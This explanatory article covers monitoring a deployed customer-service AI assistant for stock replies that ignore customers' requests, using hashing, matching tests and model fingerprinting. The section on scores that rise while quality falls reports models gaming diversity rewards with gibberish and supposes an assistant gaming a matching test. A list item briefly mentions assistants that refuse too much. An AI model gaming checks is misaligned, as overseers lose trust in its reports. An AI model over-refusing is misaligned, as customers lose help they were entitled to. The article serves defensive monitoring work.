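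A language model can group the pairs by task. It should read only the requests, because a stock reply repeated across complaints could lead it to put them all in the same group. It will probably misclassify some requests. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, commercial models assigned prompts to the correct category out of eight broad ones about 85% of the time, and open-weight models about 50%.

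Next, the monitor removes greetings, legal notices and any other text the operator requires, because a long notice can make two different answers look alike. It also replaces names, amounts and order numbers with placeholders. It must keep the original text on file, since the matching test needs those details.

### Finding near-duplicates

Comparing every pair in a million replies would take about 500 billion comparisons. Hashing avoids nearly all of them. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts get the same code, so a program can find exact copies by sorting the codes. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses this method for exact copies and another, *MinHash*, for near copies.

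MinHash first breaks each text into overlapping runs of a few characters. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. The program applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps the smallest result. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) explains that the probability of two texts having the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because every run is equally likely to produce the smallest result, and the two texts agree only if that run is in both. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each text a short signature, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity of the texts.

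The program still has to decide which signatures to compare. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes the cleaning of multilingual training data, uses signatures of 112 values split into 14 bands of 8. Two texts become candidates if all eight values match in at least one band. For texts with similarity s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
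|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% |

The program then estimates each candidate pair's similarity and keeps those at 0.8 or above. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), exact verification ensures that accepted matches are real but can't recover pairs the search missed. Missing a pair hardly matters for a stock reply, because each copy has hundreds of other matches.

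Short replies need more care because changing one detail can sharply lower their similarity. "Your refund of £14.20 is on its way" contains 31 runs of five characters. Changing the amount to £36.75 changes nine of them, so the two messages share 22 of the 40 distinct runs across both, a similarity of 0.55. The search would probably miss this pair, though a person would call the messages copies. Replacing the amount with a placeholder makes them identical.

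The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Beam's developers used 0.95 when comparing training samples with each other, but 0.80 when one sample came from an evaluation, to catch more possible leaks. A shop could likewise use a lower threshold for complaints than for questions about opening hours.

Hashing can't match "Thanks for writing, we are looking into it" with "Thank you, our team is checking this now", because they share almost no wording. To catch such paraphrases, the monitor needs embeddings and an index that finds each reply's nearest neighbours without comparing every pair.

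Both searches produce pairs of replies, which the program links into groups. A chain of small differences can join two replies that have little in common, so the program should also check that each reply is close to a typical one in its group.

### Checking that the requests differ

Users also repeat themselves. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that exact matching classed 5.81% of 13,197 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as duplicates, while MinHash classed 31.32%. If almost a third of a shop's requests were near-duplicates, a good assistant would send many near-duplicate replies.

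For each group of replies, the monitor has to estimate how many different needs the requests express. Embeddings can group requests with similar meanings, and a judge model can then check pairs of requests to see whether the same reply could properly serve both customers. During an outage, this check would group "Is your site down?" with "I can't log in", despite their different wording.

Embeddings can also make the opposite mistake and group requests that differ in one decisive fact, so the operator also needs the changed-detail test.

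### Matching replies to requests

In the matching test, a program could try to pick out the request that each reply answered from, say, eight candidates. The seven wrong requests should come from the same task but need different responses. If they came from the whole log, the program could often find the right one by topic alone. A generic reply like "We're looking into your parcel" would then seem specific if the other seven requests were about kettles.

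An embedding model can find the request closest to the reply. Models trained to match pairs do this much better than models trained for other tasks, as the translation research showed. A judge model costs more but can detect that a reply about a refund doesn't answer a question about a repair. An operator that runs its own open-weight model could instead use that model's probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did for agents' reasoning.

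Before the test, the program should remove passages that merely repeat the customer's message, because they would let a stock reply pass.

Shuffling the replies within each task provides a comparison. A judge reads each reply beside its own request, then beside another customer's, and decides each time whether the reply fits. With invented results:

| Task | Fits its own request | Fits another customer's request |
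|---|---|---|
| Refund status | 94% | 9% |
| Complaints | 88% | 81% |
| Website outage | 97% | 96% |

The 88% score for complaints is less healthy than it looks, because the replies still score 81% when shuffled among customers, which means most of them would have suited somebody else. The outage replies are just as interchangeable, but those customers all needed the same information. The operator can find generic replies by shuffling, but has to look at the requests to know whether the replies are a fault.

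Shuffling also tests the matching program. After a shuffle, the program should pick the assigned request one time in eight. A much higher score would point to a mistake in the set-up, such as always listing the assigned request first when the program favours the first option.

### What it costs

The resources needed depend mostly on which steps cover all the traffic. The table's figures are based on 112 hash values per reply, an embedding of 768 numbers for each request and each reply, and four bytes per number.

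| | 1 million replies a month | 10 million replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair | 500 billion comparisons | 50 trillion comparisons |
| Storing hash signatures | 0.4 GB | 4 GB |
| Storing embeddings | 6 GB | 61 GB |
| Judging a fixed sample | 5,000 calls | 5,000 calls |

If traffic grows tenfold, the number of pairs grows a hundredfold, but the number of signatures and embeddings grows only tenfold. The judge's workload needn't grow, because the precision of an estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the log. At about 1,000 tokens per call, 5,000 calls use 5 million tokens, while judging every reply would use a billion.

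One popular reply can undo the saving from hashing. If 20,000 customers get identical text, those copies alone make about 200 million candidate pairs. The program should merge exact copies first and record the number of copies of each.

### Base rates for a million replies

Suppose an assistant sends a million replies in a month. Of these, 2% are legitimately alike, and 0.1% are failures in which the assistant sent a stock reply that ignored the request. Suppose also that the search for near-duplicates finds exactly these 21,000 replies, and that the matching test then flags 80% of the failures and, by mistake, 2% of the rest. All of these figures are invented.

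| What raises an alarm | Failures flagged | Good replies flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.8% |
| Mismatch with the request | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Both | 800 | 400 | 67% |

Either condition alone produces about twenty or more false alarms for every failure. Requiring both gives two correct alarms for every false one but misses 200 failures. Raunak and colleagues combined the same two conditions to find bad translations.

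The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the matching test's false-alarm rate for legitimate copies. It would be 89% if that rate were 0.5%, but only 29% if the rate were 10%. The rate could well be higher for legitimate copies than for ordinary replies, because legitimate copies tend to be short and general, like "Yes, that's fine," and give the test little to match.

The share of alarms that are correct also falls when failures are rarer. If only 0.01% of replies failed, the monitor would flag 80 failures and the same 400 good replies, so 17% of its alarms would be correct.

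The operator can improve these odds by judging groups instead of single replies. In a group of 200 copies, the test would flag about 4 if the reply were legitimate and about 160 if it were a failure. An alarm set at 40 flags would easily separate the two cases. But this assumes that the test's errors are independent, and the test might misjudge a very general reply every time.

The arithmetic is also valid only if failures are near-duplicates, and template collapse doesn't always produce those. To catch other failures, the operator should run the matching test on a random sample of all replies and track the average score, without trying to flag each bad reply.

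### When the same answer is right

Some kinds of legitimate sameness need their own rules:

- **Facts.** Everyone who asks about the returns period should get the same number of days. The monitor only has to confirm that they asked about it.
- **Refusals.** An assistant may decline many different requests in the same words. The requests differ, so a refusal can fail the matching test even when it is right. A reviewer has to decide whether the assistant should have refused each request, because a model that refuses too much produces the same pattern.
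- **Emergency messages.** A customer whose kettle is smoking and one who smells gas from a heater may both need to hear that they should leave the room and call for help. Varying the wording for its own sake could make the message less clear.
- **Cached answers.** A cache stores a finished reply and reuses it when a program treats a new request as equivalent to an old one. The copies are deliberate, but the program can be wrong about which requests are equivalent. The monitor should compare the new request with the one that first produced the reply.
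- **Equal treatment.** When two customers have the same claim, a difference between the decisions would be the fault.

An operator could keep a list of approved replies, but each entry needs to specify when the reply is correct as well as its wording. For example, "Our website is down" is correct during an outage. If the assistant keeps sending it after the site has recovered, checking only the wording would miss the failure.

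### Setting expectations for each task

The kind of variety to expect also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, by Shomik Jain and colleagues, sorts prompts into eight types by what would make two responses meaningfully different. The shop examples here are invented.

| Type of task | Example from a shop | What could usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | How long do I have to return this? | Nothing |
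| Several correct answers | Name a kettle that costs under £30 | Which correct answer it gives |
| Random choice | Pick a colour for me | Which option it picks |
| Problem with one solution | What is 15% off £48? | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | How can I fit this in a small kitchen? | The approach |
| Factual explanation | Why do kettles get limescale? | Which facts it covers |
| Creative writing | Write a birthday card | Plot, tone or style |
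| Advice or opinion | What should I buy my mother? | The view or suggestion |

To test this scheme, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o's responses were meaningfully different. Half of them worked without the scheme, and three judge models that knew each task's type had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with their majority verdicts, higher than those of any general diversity score. Each of the seven types tested had only 15 pairs, so the perfect scores on some types don't mean much.

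The pairs were also answers to the same prompt, so the study measured per-input diversity. A shop therefore can't treat the last column as a target for answers to different customers, but it can use the column to decide what to compare. For refunds, the monitor should compare the decision and the amount, and for gifts, the suggestion. If the assistant recommends the same scented candle for a mother, a teenage nephew and a colleague with asthma, the monitor should detect the repetition even when the three messages are worded differently.

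The operator still has to set a normal level for each task from its own past traffic, after people have checked that the traffic was sound.

### Detecting that the model has changed

A company that rents a model may not know when its supplier updates it or moves it to different hardware. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that looks for such changes from outside:

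1. It sends a fixed set of prompts to the model several times each, 800 requests in all, and turns the short answers into embeddings. This collection is the model's *fingerprint*.
2. For each prompt, it measures the *energy distance* between the new answers and those in an earlier baseline fingerprint, and adds up the results.
3. It mixes the old and new answers for each prompt, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a total at least as large. If this almost never happens, the model has probably changed.
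4. It combines the evidence from successive fingerprints. When the total passes a threshold, it reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

The energy distance is

2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

Suppose that half of an assistant's answers to one prompt used to offer a refund and half a replacement, and that now every answer offers a refund. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they offer the same thing and 1 if they don't. The average distance is 0.5 between old and new answers, 0.5 among the old answers, and 0 among the new ones. The energy distance is twice the first average minus the other two, or 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If nothing had changed, it would be 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

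Leshin and colleagues tested the system with hourly fingerprints. The first check after a change was enough to detect a new model family, a new version, different software for running the model, or lower numerical precision. Detecting a small drop in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks.

It also found differences between companies that host the same model. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of Kimi K2 from one host triggered an alarm, while the copy run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. In December, another host confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. None of these alarms shows that the model's answers got worse, so the operator would still have to read some of the answers.

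A fixed set of prompts has one big advantage over live traffic. Customers' questions change with the season and the news, which shifts the replies even if the model stays the same, whereas a fixed set removes that source of change. It also leaves a lot out:

- If the monitor contacts the model directly, it can't notice a fault in the shop's own software that drops customers' messages or adds a bad instruction.
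- A fault may affect only subjects, languages or long conversations that the prompts don't cover.
- If the assistant was already ignoring requests when the monitor took its baseline, the fault will look normal. The same happens after a change, when the new behaviour becomes the baseline.
- Rare habits, such as ChatGPT's goblins, are unlikely to appear in only 800 answers.

The shop can fix the first problem by sending the prompts through the same web page that customers use. It can also run a matching test on the answers, which would show both whether they fit the prompts and whether they have changed.

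### Scores that rise while the assistant gets worse

Measures of variety in wording can stay level while the ideas become less varied. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated research loops, in which an AI agent repeatedly edits a program, runs it and keeps the edits that improve a score. It measured how much the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits differed. It also sorted the edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the learning rate, and computed the entropy of the mix.

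On a task that trained a small model to follow instructions, the difference in text stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 while the entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This is equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds of edit to 3.3. The agent kept changing different lines of code while trying fewer ideas, and He and colleagues point out that a monitor of the text alone would have raised no alarm. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely helped, as the average final entropy was 1.24 nats instead of 1.18.

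Those edits all belonged to one project, so they aren't comparable to replies to different customers. But a shop's assistant could easily reword the same apology in hundreds of ways, so the operator should compute entropy over what the replies offer, such as a refund, a replacement or a promise to investigate, as well as over their wording.

Using a measure as a training target causes more trouble. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a numbered strategy label in each prompt and rewarded a model for making its answer depend on the label. They wanted the model to solve maths problems in a different way for each label, but in some runs it earned the reward by producing a different kind of gibberish for each one.

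In one run with a Llama model, the information score averaged 6.35 near the end of training, when accuracy was 1%. A Qwen run scored 8.05 with 95.4% accuracy, so a high score did not show whether the answers made sense. Another Qwen model distinguished some labels by answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. The score was also not a strict measure of mutual information, since five equally likely labels can carry at most 2.3 bits.

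Shah and colleagues rewarded information about the label, whereas a shop would want information about the request. The same loophole still exists, because an assistant trained to pass a matching test could restate each customer's message and then give everyone the same advice.

Rewarding variety can cause errors. When Jain and colleagues used general instructions to produce diverse responses, models gave an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. Automated judges have also given high scores to a single reply repeated for every request.

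The safest course is to keep the monitor's score out of training and to hold back one measure entirely. In one study, He and colleagues did this with a set of tests that no part of their system could read. They also found that only 38–49% of the improvement in an ordinary loop's own score carried over to separate tests of the same ability. A shop could keep a set of human-labelled replies away from whoever adjusts the assistant.

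### Who runs such a monitor

A search found no developers that check a live assistant's replies across different requests and compare them with those requests. Companies may do this without publishing it.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes the nearest production case, an unnamed recommendation system that began showing people highly repetitive content. Its accuracy measures stayed healthy and clicks were flat. Engineers confirmed the problem only about one to two weeks later, when they deliberately measured the variety of its output. The account includes no measurements of the loss of variety itself.

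Pandey recommends tracking the entropy of outputs, the number of categories and the rate of repeats. In Pandey's simulation, the number of categories falls from 20 to 8 and then to 3 over five weeks, while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. That contrast is weak evidence because the simulation held accuracy steady by design.

The entropy score also has a flaw that an operator should avoid. It was slightly higher in the fourth week (0.973) than in the first (0.965), although the number of categories had fallen from 20 to 8. The score appears to divide entropy by its maximum for the categories still in use, so it measures only how evenly the outputs are spread among them. Dividing by the maximum for the original 20 would have given about 0.68 in the fourth week and 0.32 in the fifth.

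Some researchers track sameness across inputs while developing a model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn another model's internal state back into the text that caused it. They counted outputs identical to those for other inputs, and considered these more worrying than repetition within one output because they suggest that the model is ignoring its input. When they compared training rewards, identical outputs stayed below 1% while repetition within outputs rose. They counted only exact copies, so they could have missed reworded ones.

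Failures that trigger no alarm seem to be common more generally. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning that every measurement in use looked normal while the system was failing. The sample is small and can only include failures that somebody eventually noticed. Pandey was Bajaj's second annotator, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

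### What validation would require

An operator could first test the monitor by replacing 0.1% of the replies in a copy of a month's log with stock ones and counting how many the monitor finds. The operator should also run a test copy of the assistant with real faults, such as a deleted message or a bad system prompt, because invented stock replies may be easier to spot than the ones a broken assistant would write.

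To estimate what the monitor misses in ordinary traffic, which planted failures can't show, reviewers have to label a sample that includes unflagged replies, without knowing which ones were flagged. In the example above, 200 of the 998,800 unflagged replies were failures, so reviewers would have to read about 50,000 at random to find ten. All 200 were among the 19,800 near-duplicates that the matching test cleared, so reading 1,000 of those would also turn up about ten. The operator should sample that group heavily and the rest of the log lightly, then weight the results by each group's share of the log.

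Much depends on the false-alarm rate for legitimate copies, so it should be estimated separately. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled examples. These should come from many different groups of copies, since 3,000 copies of one outage message would be little help in estimating the rate for refusals.

Finally, the operator could run the monitor on old logs from before and during known faults, with its thresholds already fixed. For each fault, the operator would record when the alarm would have sounded and when the first employee or customer noticed. The operator should also compare the monitor with a simple count of complaints and rephrased requests, which costs much less. If that count usually rose first, the monitor could still help find the cause of a fault, but it would not give early warning.
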